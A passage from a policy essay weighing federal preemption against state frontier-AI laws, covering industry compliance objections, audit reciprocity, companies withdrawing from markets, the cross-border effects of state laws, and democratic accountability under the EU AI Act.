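Companies object that they cannot follow many different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that would let them do it. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork," according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

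The problem is real but smaller for frontier laws than the totals suggest. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most had nothing to do with training frontier models. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions.

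A developer can also meet several audit laws with one audit if it follows the strictest. This doesn't work if one state requires the full report to be public and another forbids publishing the same details, or if each requires an auditor it has approved itself. States can prevent this by accepting one another's audits. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with its own.

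Schruers also warned that smaller services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. A developer could leave a small state fairly cheaply, but leaving California, New York and Illinois would mean giving up about a fifth of the American population. Larger markets can lose products too. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a new model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation there. Withdrawal would undermine the protection that having laws in several jurisdictions is supposed to give, because a company that leaves a market no longer has to follow that market's rules.

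The most difficult objection is that a state's law can affect people who cannot vote there. If Illinois makes a developer change a model, people in Texas use the changed model too. Executive Order 14365 includes a similar complaint that some state laws reach beyond state borders. The Supreme Court has given states considerable freedom to pass laws that have effects in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

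Fiefia opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This division is reasonable in principle, because a catastrophe in one state could harm people in all of them, and every American can vote for Congress. But it would remove the extra protection where the Example Act needs it. If federal law instead set a minimum and let states go further, Texans would have a vote on the minimum, but Illinois could still affect the models they use.

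European voters have less control over the AI Act than they would over a national law. A German who wants the Act repealed can help elect a new government in Berlin, and the Act may still remain in force. A treaty spreads responsibility further, because a government that has come to dislike licensing can blame its treaty partners for keeping it. If a developer withdrew a useful model after failing audits under four laws, each of the four legislatures could blame the other three.
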